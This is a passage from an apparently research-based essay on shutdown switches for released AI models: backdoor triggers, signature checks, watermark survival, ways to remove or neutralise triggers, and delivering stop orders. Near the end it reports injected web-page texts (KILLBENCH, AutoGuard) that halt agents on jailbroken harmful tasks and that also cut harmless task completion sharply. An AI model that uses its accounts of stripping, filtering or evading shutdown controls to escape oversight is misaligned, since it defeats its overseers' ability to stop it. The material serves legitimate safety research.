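1. The customer uploads his training examples.
2. The company adds 11 harmful questions with safe answers, one for each category of harm, and puts a secret prompt of 150 random tokens in front of each.
3. The company fine-tunes the model on the combined data.
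4. Whenever anyone uses the finished model, the company puts the secret prompt ahead of the conversation, where the user can't see it.

A customer who uploads harmful examples strengthens the trigger, because those examples replace the ordinary ones in the formula and show the model complying when the secret prompt is absent.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples and then asked them harmful questions. The table gives the share of questions the models did not refuse. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases.

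| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| After the attack, no defence | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| After the attack, 11 plain refusals added | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| After the attack, 11 refusals with the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The secret prompt restored the Llama model's refusals almost completely. GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered nearly three times as many harmful questions as before the attack, though far fewer than with plain refusals. The method also worked when the harmful examples were mixed with 1,000 examples of a genuine task. When that task was summarising dialogue, the undefended Llama model answered 72% of harmful questions. The defended model answered 10.6% and wrote summaries almost as well.

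Two further tests on Llama show that the effect comes from training the model on the secret prompt. A model trained on plain refusals still answered 33.1% of harmful questions when given the prompt. The model trained with the prompt answered 3.6% when the prompt was present and 26.2% when it was left out. A prompt made of random tokens also worked better than readable instructions, which left the rate above 7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a string unlike anything else in the data is easier for the model to pick out.

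The method assumes that the company controls both the fine-tuning and the running of the model. With released weights, the owner of a copy controls both. He can leave out the secret prompt, since its only purpose is to restrict him, or fine-tune the model without the 11 protective examples, which puts him in the position of the attacker in the second row of the table.

A shutdown trigger avoids part of this problem, because the key holder supplies it when she wants the model to stop. The trigger still has to reach the copy, and the copy's owner must not have removed the trained response. The trigger itself also has a problem.

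### A fixed phrase works for everyone

Suppose a developer trains a model to stop whenever it reads a certain random phrase. Like a plain password, the phrase stops being secret once it is used, because the owner of any copy that receives it can read it. That owner can then halt other copies, for example by putting the phrase on a web page they will visit. An owner who wants to keep his copy running can filter the phrase out of its input. After one use, an outsider can send the order with as little effort as the key holder, so the asymmetry is 1.

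Anthropic's Claude models have a public stop phrase. To let developers test how their software handles refusals, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave them a fixed string that makes Claude break off its answer as if a safety filter had stopped it. The software then has to remove the message that triggered the refusal from the conversation, or the refusals continue.

Frichette points out in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that outsiders could halt other people's software just by putting the string somewhere Claude would read it, such as a support ticket, a shared chat or a wiki page. If the software saved the conversation and sent it back to Claude each time, a single message could stop it from working until somebody deleted that message. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding the string to every page of a blog to try to reduce spam written by language models. When asked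 about a page on the site, Claude paused the chat.

Anthropic had published the string deliberately, so nobody had to steal or record it. According to Frichette, the company had patched the behaviour by May 2026. Anthropic could do this because it runs the service. In a released model, the string would keep working on every copy whose owner had not removed the model's response to it or filtered the input.

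Using a different phrase each time would help only a little, because the developer would have to train all the phrases into the model before release, and each would become public when the key holder used it. The key holder needs a trigger she can use repeatedly without showing observers how to make another one.

### Putting a signature check in the model

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how to build a trigger that only a key holder can fire. They meant it as a warning. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves loans, and the firm secretly keeps a way to get any application approved. A developer could use the same construction to keep a legitimate control over a released model.

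The first, simple version of the trigger uses a checksum. The network divides its input into groups of numbers and checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even. If the results match a stored pattern, the trigger fires. With 2,048 groups, an ordinary input has a one in 2²⁰⁴⁸ chance of matching by accident. But because the pattern is stored in the network, anyone who can read the network can make a matching input. Someone who sees enough triggered inputs can also work out the pattern.

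Replacing the checksum with a digital signature solves this, because the network then needs to store only the public key. The private key stays with the key holder. If h is the original model, the new model h′ works as follows:

**h′(w, y, s) = (−1)^y if s is a valid signature of (w, y)**

**h′(w, y, s) = h(w, y, s) otherwise**

The input is a string of bits in three parts. Most of it is w, the single bit y sets the answer the key holder wants, and s is where she can put a signature. The data in an ordinary input will practically never form a valid signature, so the original model answers.

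In the toy RSA example from earlier, the signature for the message 4 was 16. Suppose w is 10 and y is 0. Joined together, they form the binary number 100, which is 4, so the key holder puts 16 in the place reserved for s. The checker accepts the signature, and the model outputs (−1)⁰ = 1, whatever h would have output. If someone changes y to 1 to get the opposite output, the message becomes 101, or 5. The trigger doesn't fire because 16 is not a valid signature for 5.

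The designer builds the checker directly and runs it in parallel with the original network, so this trigger, unlike those Wang's team used, does not depend on a model learning from examples. A neural network can do the arithmetic needed to check a signature, and with some signature schemes the checker needs only four layers.

### What the theorem guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a designer can add such a trigger to the product of any training procedure, and that the trigger will be *non-replicable*. This means that seeing it used does not help anyone else fire it. The proof relies on several conditions:

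- The signature scheme must be strongly unforgeable. Even someone who has obtained signatures on many messages of his choice must be unable to produce a new valid pair of message and signature. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do.
- The input must have room for the signature and at least two more bits.
- The attacker must have limited computing power. Formally, his running time may grow only as a polynomial in the length of the key. His chance of success is then negligible, though not zero.

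The definition compares two attackers who both have the complete model. One of them can also send inputs to the key holder, as many as he likes within his limited running time, and receive triggered versions of them. Each attacker then has to produce two similar inputs that the model treats differently, and he can't simply hand back a triggered input that he received. The trigger is non-replicable if

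**P(success with triggered examples) − P(success with the model alone)**

is negligible. The definition has to be a comparison because many classifiers have natural weak spots, where a tiny change to the input reverses the answer without any trigger. The theorem does not remove those.

The proof has two cases. If a successful attacker's new input contains a valid signature, he has forged the signature, which contradicts the first condition. If it doesn't, he has found a natural weak spot, and he didn't need the key holder's help to find it, because he could have made his own pair of keys, put his public key into the model in place of the real one, and produced all the triggered examples himself.

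The guarantee therefore holds against people who can read every weight, which is essential for a released model. They can find the public key and study how the checker works, but they can't make a new order. The researchers also prove that people who can only send inputs and read the answers can't detect the trigger. The proof doesn't cover people who have the weights, and the researchers say these people may be able to tell that the model contains a checker. That isn't a problem for a developer who has announced the control. But someone who finds the checker in the weights may be able to remove it, as with any signature check.

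Another construction in the same paper is harder to detect, but a single use can reveal the key. The key is a fixed list of numbers that the key holder adds to an input, so anyone who has both the original input and the triggered one can subtract the first from the second to get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a naturally trained model can have a trigger that is both non-replicable and undetectable to people with the weights.

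Their proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) has since demonstrated backdoors in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. These backdoors resist attempts to bring out their behaviour without the key.

### What a shutdown order should contain

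Non-replicability does not stop exact copies from working. If the key holder signs only the word "stop", anyone who records the message can send it again, and the signature will still be valid. This is called a replay, and it makes such an order almost as easy to misuse as a fixed phrase. To prevent replays, the key holder has to include in the order when and where it applies, and sign all of it.

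Suppose a developer has released a model called Heron 2, and a hosting company called Northgate discovers that intruders have taken over its copies. The key holder wants to halt those copies for a week while Northgate repairs its systems. Her order could look like this:

| Part of the order | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Heron 2 | Someone could use the order to halt Heron 3, or any other model with the same public key |
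| Date | Issued 9 March 2027, valid for seven days | Someone could save the order and halt Northgate's copies again a year later |
| Scope | Copies run by Northgate | A competitor could send the order to a hospital that runs Heron 2 and halt its copy too |
| Signature | Covers all of the above | Anyone could write an order, or change the date or scope of a genuine one |

In practice, the key holder signs a short fingerprint calculated from the whole order. In a toy version, let the model be number 5, the day number 12 and the scope number 3, and let the fingerprint be their sum, 20. The toy key turns 20 into the signature 26, and checking 26 gives 20 again. If someone changes the day to 13, the fingerprint becomes 21 and the order fails. (A sum makes a terrible fingerprint, because day 13 with scope 2 also gives 20. Real systems use functions for which nobody is known to be able to find two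 messages with the same result.)

Makers of connected devices face a similar problem when they send out new firmware, the device's built-in software. *RFC 9124*, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, describes the information that should accompany a firmware update. The threats it lists include old firmware and firmware meant for a different device. Its requirements include identifiers for the vendor and type of device, an expiration time, and sequence numbers that only increase.

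A shutdown order would need a sequence number if the key holder can also send an order to resume. Otherwise, the intruders at Northgate could save an earlier "resume" order that is still valid and replay it after she tells the copies to stop. With numbered orders, a copy that has obeyed order 14 ignores order 13. The Update Framework, a system for protecting software updates, uses the same idea. According to its *Roles and metadata*, the receiving software can refuse files older than those it has already seen. But The Update Framework also warns of attacks that push version numbers so high that every later update looks out of date. Only someone with the private key could do this with signed orders, but a thief who has the key or a careless key holder could make copies ignore all later orders.

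These protections also depend on the current time, a record of past orders, and the identity of whoever is running the model, none of which the model file contains. The surrounding software has to supply this information, and the owner controls that software. The date and scope still protect owners from misuse of the control, such as an outsider replaying an old order, because the outsider can't change the clock on the owner's machine. But they don't help the key holder against an uncooperative owner, who can set his clock forward so that a genuine order appears to have expired, or claim to be outside its scope.

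The key holder also has to choose how long an order lasts. A short period limits replays, but a fresh copy of the original download will run normally if it is started after the order expires, so she would have to keep issuing new orders. If she wants to stop every copy permanently, she can leave out the expiry date and set the scope to all copies. Replays would then do no harm, because they would only spread an order that she wants everyone to receive. However, a mistaken order of this kind would be hard to undo.

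### A working checker for an image classifier

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) connected a signature checker to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and used it to protect the model in several ways. They tested it on two image collections, CIFAR-10 (10 categories) and ImageNet (1,000 categories).

For user authentication, the checker lets the classifier's answers through only if the user has a valid key. With the right key, accuracy was the same as without a checker, at 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and 80.1% on ImageNet. With a wrong key, it fell to 9.9% and 0.09%, about the same as guessing.

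The checker can also help prove who owns a model. Ngo and colleagues assigned deliberately wrong labels to 100 images. With valid signatures, the model gave all 100 wrong labels. Without them, it gave 14% of the labels on the CIFAR-10 version and none on the ImageNet version. An owner who suspects somebody is offering a stolen copy as a service could ask an auditor to run this test.

Each of 100 simulated users had a different set of labels so that leaks could be traced. Each user's copy matched its own labels perfectly, but matched another user's labels on average only 10% of the time for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet. The highest match with another user's labels was 23%, so a leaked copy could clearly be traced to the user who received it.

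Ngo and colleagues used Dilithium2, a signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its signatures are 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 bytes for the older Ed25519, but a shutdown order could easily include one that long. The extra length seems worth accepting in a released model because the developer can't replace the public key later.

A shutdown control should not adopt one feature of their authentication scheme, in which the user gives his private key to the system that runs the model and the system signs on his behalf. If a key holder did this with a downloaded copy of the model, the copy's owner could read the key and issue orders himself. The key holder would have to sign the order on her own machine and send only the signed order.

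Ngo and colleagues also keep the checker separate from the classifier. Fine-tuning the classifier therefore leaves the checker unchanged, but anyone who has the files can disconnect the checker. The researchers assume in all of their schemes that outsiders can only send images and receive answers, and they leave protection against people who hold the model itself to future work.

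## Keeping the trigger from being removed

The owner of a copy can disconnect a separate signature checker. If the trigger is built into the weights instead, removing it requires changing the model itself. Further training can still overwrite the trigger, and the owner can also find it and cut it out, or neutralise it without finding it.

Most research on these problems treats the trigger as a threat, with whoever plants it as the attacker and whoever removes it as the defender. With a shutdown switch, the developer plants the trigger, so any method for cleaning a backdoored model would also help an owner strip the switch.

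### Overwriting it by training

There seems to be little direct evidence on how long a shutdown trigger survives fine-tuning, but developers face the same problem when they mark a model so that they can recognise it later. The mark has to stay in the weights while other people train the model further. Some developers use a watermark, a slight bias in the model's choice of words that a program with the right key can detect. Others use fingerprints, secret questions that the model answers in a peculiar way.

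Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B to produce watermarked text by itself. In the simplest watermark they tried, a key selects a quarter of the vocabulary, and the model uses those tokens more often than it normally would. In a typical 200-token passage, ordinary text would show as large an excess by chance about twice in 10¹⁷ tries. But when they fine-tuned watermarked models on ordinary web text, the watermarks disappeared. This makes sense, because a watermark departs from normal word choice, and ordinary text trains the model back toward it.

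A trigger should last longer because ordinary training data almost never contains the triggering input, so it has little direct effect on the response. Fingerprints work the same way and do hold up better. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its general abilities. Each fingerprint pairs a 16-token English text with a one-token answer.

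To choose the fingerprint's answer, the researchers rank the model's possible next tokens by probability, set aside the top ones until they total at least 80%, and pick one of the next three at random. For the text "For breakfast I had", the most likely tokens might be "toast" (50%), "eggs" (25%) and "cereal" (10%), followed by "fruit", "soup" and "rice". The answer could then be "soup", which is unusual but sensible.

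They then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions, and counted how many of 1,024 fingerprints still worked. In some versions, they had mixed in ordinary text and kept the weights close to the originals while adding the fingerprints, to preserve the model's general abilities.

| Type of answer | General abilities protected | Score on general tests | Fingerprints that survived |
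|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random token | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Unusual but sensible | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Unusual but sensible | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

With 8,192 fingerprints instead of 1,024, over 60% survived.

A shutdown response is probably closer to a random answer, because a model in the middle of a task would hardly ever stop on its own. But Nasery and colleagues found that fingerprints last longer when the question is a string of random tokens than when it is English with a random answer. They suspect that training on normal instructions barely affects how a model responds to such strings. A signed order looks like a random string, so the response to it might last longer too. Nasery and colleagues decided against random questions, however, because whoever runs the model can easily recognise them and filter them out.

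A developer could train in several triggers and hope that at least one survives. If each of five triggers has an independent 77% chance of surviving, all five would be lost in only about one in 1,500 models. But their chances may not be independent, since one round of fine-tuning could remove all five.

More recent work on watermarks has improved their durability without solving the problem. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, August 2026) describes a watermark built into the model's last layer and compares it with three older methods on Llama-2-7B. All four watermarks weakened over 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text (about 60 million tokens), but OpenStamp's weakened least.

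Instruction training weakened the watermarks more selectively. After a model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary text still caught 100% of OpenStamp's news passages, but only 70% of its answers to instructions. For the kind of watermark that Gu and colleagues had trained into a model, the figures were 95% and 9%. Fine-tuning seems to weaken a watermark mostly on the kind of text used in the fine-tuning. That would be a problem for a shutdown switch, because an owner who fine-tunes a copy as an office assistant will mostly use it as one, and the shutdown order has to work during that use.

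Storing the weights with 4 or 8 bits each, as many users do to save memory, hardly affected detection. Bakshi and colleagues also tried replacing the watermarked layer with a new one and training it. After 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the watermarked model. Putting the mark in a part the model needs therefore makes that part hard to discard. This only works if the developer has never published the original layer, because otherwise a user can copy it back.

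### A proof that removal does damage

*OpenStamp*'s results are measurements, and a better attack could overturn them. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, instead tried to prove that nobody can remove a watermark without ruining the model. They define this with a game:

1. The developer draws a secret key.
2. She uses it to mark the original weights x and gives the marked weights to an adversary.
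3. The adversary returns weights x′ of his own.
4. He wins if the detector finds no mark in x′ and the weights are still good, meaning that the distance ‖x − x′‖ is at most some limit ℓ.

The mark is unremovable if every adversary with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of winning. The limit on distance is essential because, without it, anyone could remove a mark by replacing the model with nonsense.

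The watermark uses the biases in the last layer, one fixed number per token, which the model adds to that token's score. The developer adds a random number, typically of size ε, to each of the n biases. The list of these numbers, Δ, is the key. To check a suspect model for the watermark, she subtracts the original biases from the suspect model's, multiplies each difference by the matching entry in Δ, and adds up the results. If Δ is (1, −1, 2), the marked model scores 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, while a model with an unrelated change of (1, 1, 0) scores 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

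The proof depends on how hard it is to guess a direction when there are many dimensions. Suppose there are 10,000 biases and ε is 1. Marking the model then moves its biases a distance of about √10,000 = 100. Someone who knew Δ could undo this with a step of length 100 in the opposite direction. A random step typically covers only about a hundredth of its length along that line, and half the time it goes the wrong way. An adversary who was guessing would therefore have to move the biases about 10,000 to remove the mark, and a model that far from the original would be useless. With n biases, removing the mark takes a change nearly √n times as large as adding it did.

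The guarantee against removal holds only if the adversary has to guess the original weights. Christ and colleagues assume that his best estimate of them is the marked model itself, and that he considers errors in every direction equally likely. This means he must know less about good text than the model has learned. They point out that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a person who knew enough could train an unmarked model.

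But the adversary can break the assumption without knowing that much. The original weights should predict good text slightly better than the marked ones, so any collection of good text gives some information about the direction of the originals, and fine-tuning uses it. This is probably why fine-tuning removes watermarks that survive random changes. In tests on OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, Christ and colleagues added random noise twice as large as a strong watermark. Text quality fell to zero out of 100, but the detector still caught at least half of the passages. Bakshi and colleagues used web text to fine-tune a model with the same type of watermark, and the watermark faded along with the others.

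The guarantee's second gap is that the proof that the mark remains detectable in the model's text covers only adversaries who change nothing but the last layer's biases. The definition would suit a shutdown switch if it were changed so that the adversary wins by producing a good model that ignores valid orders. The proof would not carry over, because it relies on the mark being a simple sum over thousands of independent numbers.

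### Finding it in the weights

An owner who knows the trigger can remove it much more precisely. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) showed that a trigger word can sometimes be read from the weights without running the suspect model.

The method needs the version of the model from before the trigger went in. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made. For each token, Khilar calculates how strongly this change acts on it:

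**s(k) = ‖ΔW · x_k‖**

Here x_k is the list of numbers that stands for token k when it reaches a given layer. A high score alone means little, because fine-tuning a model for any purpose tends to affect the same tokens. The method therefore compares each score with those from several harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model:

**z(k) = (s(k) − average harmless score) / standard deviation of the harmless scores**

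Suppose "city" scores 9, but its average score in harmless models is 8, with a standard deviation of 1. Its z-score is then only 1. If "ledger" scores 4 but averages 1 in those models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z-score is 6, which makes it the leading candidate for the trigger.

Khilar tested this on small models that answered questions about capital cities. If a question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the models agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. Otherwise they answered correctly. The method picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the true trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium.

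The method can find the trigger word without finding all the weights that make it work. When Khilar restored every weight that the method examines to its old value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. But a small edit built from the recovered word did remove the trigger, so an owner who can recover the word can probably remove the trigger too.

This may not work on a large released model. The models tested had at most about half a billion weights, and all learned the same artificial task. Khilar cites another detector that reads weights, which was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but not much better than guessing at 7 billion. The method also requires subtracting the earlier version of the model, which a developer can withhold.

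She can also hide the trigger. When Khilar trained models with a penalty on the telltale score, the method failed on both triggers at all four penalty strengths tested. The triggers still worked every time, and the models were no less accurate. Keeping the trigger out of the layers that the method examines, and disguising those layers, defeated the method in all 16 models. But in the penalised models, the trigger word still ranked first in some individual part of the network, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it.

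A signed order has no fixed trigger word to find, but the checker that verifies it also has to be hidden. Khilar describes an argument by Kaneko that training can only install a check that is learnable, and that anyone with the weights can reconstruct such a check. A secure signature check is presumably too hard to learn from examples, so the designer has to build it directly, as in the signature construction, and find another way to keep people from recognising it.

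### Neutralising it without finding it

Hiding a trigger perfectly may not be enough to protect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that avoids asking the model a question that might contain the trigger, so the defender doesn't need to find the trigger in the model.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gets 15% of sums wrong, and you need 37 + 45. You pick a random number, say 20, and have the program compute 37 + 20 = 57, 45 − 20 = 25, and then 57 + 25 = 82. This gives you an answer without running the program on 37 + 45, which might be one of the sums it gets wrong. One of the other three sums might be wrong instead, so you repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

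A similar method works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose the correct answer to x is 3x + 1, but a trigger at x = 5 makes the model output 0. The owner asks about x = 2 and x = 4 instead and gets 7 and 13. The answer rises by 3 for each unit of x, so he concludes that the answer at 5 is 16. With many input variables, he picks random points that lie on a line with the one he cares about, repeats this several times and takes the median of the results. He needs no more questions as the number of variables grows, but small errors in the model's answers can grow by a factor of roughly that number.

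Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three kinds of task:

- **Nearly linear answers.** The owner gets one clean answer at a time, as in the example.
- **Nearly polynomial answers.** He uses more points on each line and fits a curve. With n variables and a polynomial of degree d, errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, which is enormous unless d is very small.
- **Fourier-heavy answers.** He gets a complete clean model. This group includes rules that depend on only a few of the inputs, and shallow decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions.

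In the Fourier-heavy case, each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of products of its entries, such as 0.5 times the first entry plus 0.5 times the product of the second and third. "Heavy" means that no nonzero weight is tiny. A trigger that changes the answer to one input in a million can shift each weight by at most 0.000002, so it can't hide a weight of 0.5. The owner uses the suspect model only to find out which products have nonzero weights, then estimates those weights again from fresh data, so nothing of the trigger is left in the new model.

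These proofs hold however the developer hid the trigger. The owner only has to check that the model is accurate on average, which is easy, and know that the task belongs to one of these groups. Language doesn't, so nobody can yet clean a chatbot this way. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

A cruder approach is to run several models and let them vote. Nasery and colleagues study companies that pool differently fingerprinted copies of a model so that no single fingerprint shows. They counter this by giving each fingerprint to a random selection of copies, so that some fingerprints are in every copy in the pool. A shutdown trigger that is the same in every copy already has this protection. To get around it, the owner would have to include an unrelated model of similar quality in the vote and pay to run all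 the models.

### When a trigger can escape notice

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when an owner could notice a trigger as it arrives, which would let him ignore it. They treat a model as a function that answers yes or no, and again use a game:

1. The developer chooses a function f from some class, and the range of inputs it will receive.
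2. Chance picks one of those inputs, x*, as the trigger.
3. The developer makes a second function, f*, which gives a different answer from f on x* but on at most a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The owner receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

If the developer could choose the trigger, the owner could not win this game, because nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one. A real key holder chooses the orders that trigger her switch, so results that favour the owner in this game may not apply to it.

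With unlimited computing power, the owner's best chance of being right is

**max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )**

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC, short for Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is at least t" can give one point either label, but they can't say yes to 3 and no to 5, so their VC dimension is 1. If a class has a VC dimension of 1,000 and the trigger changes one answer in a billion, VC · ε is one in a million and the owner will almost always be right.

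The same quantity determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, and the owner's strategy is to learn the function. He trains several new functions on small samples of inputs and the suspect function's outputs for them. The samples will usually miss the few inputs where the developer changed the output, so the new functions mostly behave like the original. If most of them give a different output from the suspect function on the input in question, he treats that input as a trigger.

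This can take an impractical amount of computing. Christiano and colleagues prove that the owner can do it efficiently whenever the class is efficient to learn, and sometimes he can do better. In a decision tree, a trigger that affects very few inputs needs a very long branch. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a billion reaches a given branch with 30 questions, so the owner can treat any input that reaches such a branch as suspicious.

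For the class of all reasonably small computer circuits, however, no efficient strategy does noticeably better than tossing a coin, assuming that one-way functions exist and that a strong form of obfuscation is possible. Such an obfuscator scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from.

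The proof uses a function f whose yes-or-no answers look random but are computed from a secret key inside the scrambled program. To make f*, the developer alters the key so that it works everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about the answer there. She then writes in the opposite answer for x* and scrambles the program. If she had written in the correct answer instead, the program would behave exactly like f, so scrambling would make the two indistinguishable. Nobody can efficiently tell that version from f* either, because the altered key doesn't reveal which answer at x* is correct, so nobody can efficiently tell f from f*.

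### From obfuscation to a lasting switch

A large neural network can imitate any circuit of moderate size, so general methods for catching triggers can't work on every network, and a lasting switch remains possible. In principle, a developer could combine a model and its signature checker into one scrambled program, in which the owner couldn't tell which parts belong to the checker. This would be a form of model compilation that the SpecDef limit theorem doesn't rule out.

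The theorem of Christiano and colleagues shows only that the owner can't recognise a trigger in a function that produces random-looking bits, which is useless as a chatbot. It does not show that such a switch exists. The owner might still get a model without the switch by training a new one on the scrambled model's answers, though that could take far more effort than a few hours of fine-tuning, which is roughly what a designer hopes for. A real order might also be easy to spot, because a long signature looks nothing like ordinary text. And the owner presumably couldn't fine-tune a scrambled program for his own purposes.

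The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Cryptographers have shown how to build this kind of obfuscator from well-studied assumptions, but their theorems call it "efficient" only in the sense that its running time grows polynomially with program size. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even less ambitious methods, which keep the weights secret while the model runs, are orders of magnitude slower than running it normally.

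Some designers have therefore looked for ways to disguise weights that need less computation. With one scheme, TaylorMLP, a developer publishes part of the model in a transformed form. People can still run the model, but up to eight times more slowly than the original. The scheme's designers claimed that fine-tuning the released version was infeasible. If that had been true, a developer could have used the scheme to stop people from removing a trigger through training.

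Yang and colleagues broke TaylorMLP on six models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, recovering between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. Recovering the largest model's weights took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and cost $0.22. An owner could then fine-tune the recovered weights like any others, so TaylorMLP would add little to the cost of removing a switch.

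TaylorMLP's designers measured its accuracy and speed in detail, but they never defined "secure" or tried to prove that the scheme was secure. Yang and colleagues propose three definitions. The weakest requires only that nobody can recover the original weights. The other two require, respectively, that nobody can run the released model with less computation than the developer intended, and that nobody can tell which of two original models a release came from. TaylorMLP failed the weakest definition, and under mild conditions any scheme that fails it also fails the other two.

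One recommended approach is for designers to start from a precise definition, prove that breaking the scheme would require solving a problem that cryptographers already believe is hard, and then try to break it anyway before anyone relies on it.

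## Getting a shutdown order to a running copy

Even a trigger that nobody can find or remove does nothing until the order reaches the model. A language model receives only what the surrounding program passes to it, and the owner of a downloaded copy controls that program. The owner can keep the copy running by leaving the order out of the model's input, without forging a signature or retraining the weights.

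The difficulty of getting a shutdown order to a running copy depends on where the copy runs and what it reads. An offline copy on the owner's machine receives only what the owner gives it, so a shutdown order needs the owner's cooperation. A hosted copy runs on the servers of a company that rents out access to it. That company could pass the order to the model, but it doesn't need to, because it can stop the program or turn off the server. The difficulty is getting the company to act, which is mostly a matter of legal powers. An agent is a model whose program lets it browse the web, run commands or use other tools. It reads pages that its owner didn't write, so an outsider can get an order to it without the owner's help.

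Shutdown orders are much easier to deliver when one company runs every copy of a model, as a recent case shows. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages over the following weeks.

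### Stopping an agent through the pages it reads

Since agents read the web, a website might be able to halt one by displaying the right text. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test how well this works. It contains 550 requests for harmful work, such as collecting people's personal details or scanning a site for security holes, each disguised using one of ten known patterns for getting past a model's refusals. The researchers put a stopping text on the second page the agent opened and recorded whether it stopped on reading the text, stopped later, or carried on to the end.

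The researchers compared four kinds of text: a blunt instruction to stop, a legal notice citing computer-crime laws, a string of odd tokens that an algorithm had tuned to provoke refusals, and AutoGuard, a text meant to convince the agent that its task is illegitimate. AutoGuard came from an automated search in which one model proposed texts and the researchers' program kept the one that worked best on a range of other models.

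AutoGuard halted a Grok-4.3 agent in 98.11% of trials when the agent could see images of the pages as well as read them, and a text-only GPT-5.2 agent in 82.76%. Both figures exclude trials in which the agent refused before it saw AutoGuard's text. The GPT-5.2 agent refused early in 24.18% of all trials and stopped when it read the text in 62.75%, which is 82.76% of the remaining 75.82%.

| Model | Ran to the end with no stopping text | Halted by AutoGuard, text-only agent | Halted, agent that also sees images | Halted, agent told to ignore stop signals |
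|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 92.70% | 74.38% | 98.11% | 32.31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.80% | 82.76% | 91.30% | 18.52% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 60.50% | 47.82% | 65.07% | 13.48% |
| Gemma4-31B | 99.50% | 22.36% | 25.65% | 1.26% |

The text clearly made a large difference to Grok-4.3, which otherwise finished nearly everything. GPT-5.2 is harder to judge, because it refused most of the requests without any help. Some of the halts credited to AutoGuard were probably refusals that would have happened anyway, although the agent's written reasoning cited the text in about 90% of them. A simpler measure is how often the agent carried on to the end. For the text-only GPT-5.2 agent this fell from 37.80% to 12.16%, or about a third of what it was. (The researchers give one baseline per model, not one per type of agent, so the comparison is rough.)

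AutoGuard worked much less well on Qwen and Gemma, the two open-weight models of the four in the table, which is bad news for anyone who wants to stop a released model this way. The last column is worse news, because it covers trials in which the researchers gave the agent standing instructions to ignore stop signals on web pages. An owner can do the same in a few sentences, without changing the weights.

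The text works largely through the model's safety training, which inclines it to stop when something suggests that its task is unauthorised. It involves no key or planted trigger. The legal notice is the clearest example, stopping the text-only GPT-5.2 agent in 73.45% of trials but a version of Qwen with its refusals removed in only 0.16%. AutoGuard still stopped that version of Qwen in 39.47% of trials, so safety training can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing the refusals changed how the model responds to its user but mostly didn't affect how it responds to text on web pages.

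Because there is no key, anyone can use the text on any agent. Lee and colleagues tested its effect on a GPT-5.2 agent doing 250 harmless tasks. The agent completed 78.66% of them without added text, 22.00% with AutoGuard's text on the page, and 0.80% with the blunt instruction. Claude's public stop phrase caused the same problem. To limit the damage, the researchers suggest putting the text only where harm is likely, such as on payment pages. They see it as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated way to tell agents what they may do.

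The rates are also upper limits, because the experiment ensured that every agent that reached the second page saw the text. A real agent might never visit the page, or its program might cut the text out. Software that protects agents from malicious instructions on web pages would presumably remove this sort of text too, and owners have good reasons to install it.

### Letting the agent check the signature

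An agent that can check signatures has a way to tell the key holder's order from something a stranger left on a web page. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, tested whether agents stop when they have such a check. Their method turns a recording of an agent at work into a shutdown test:

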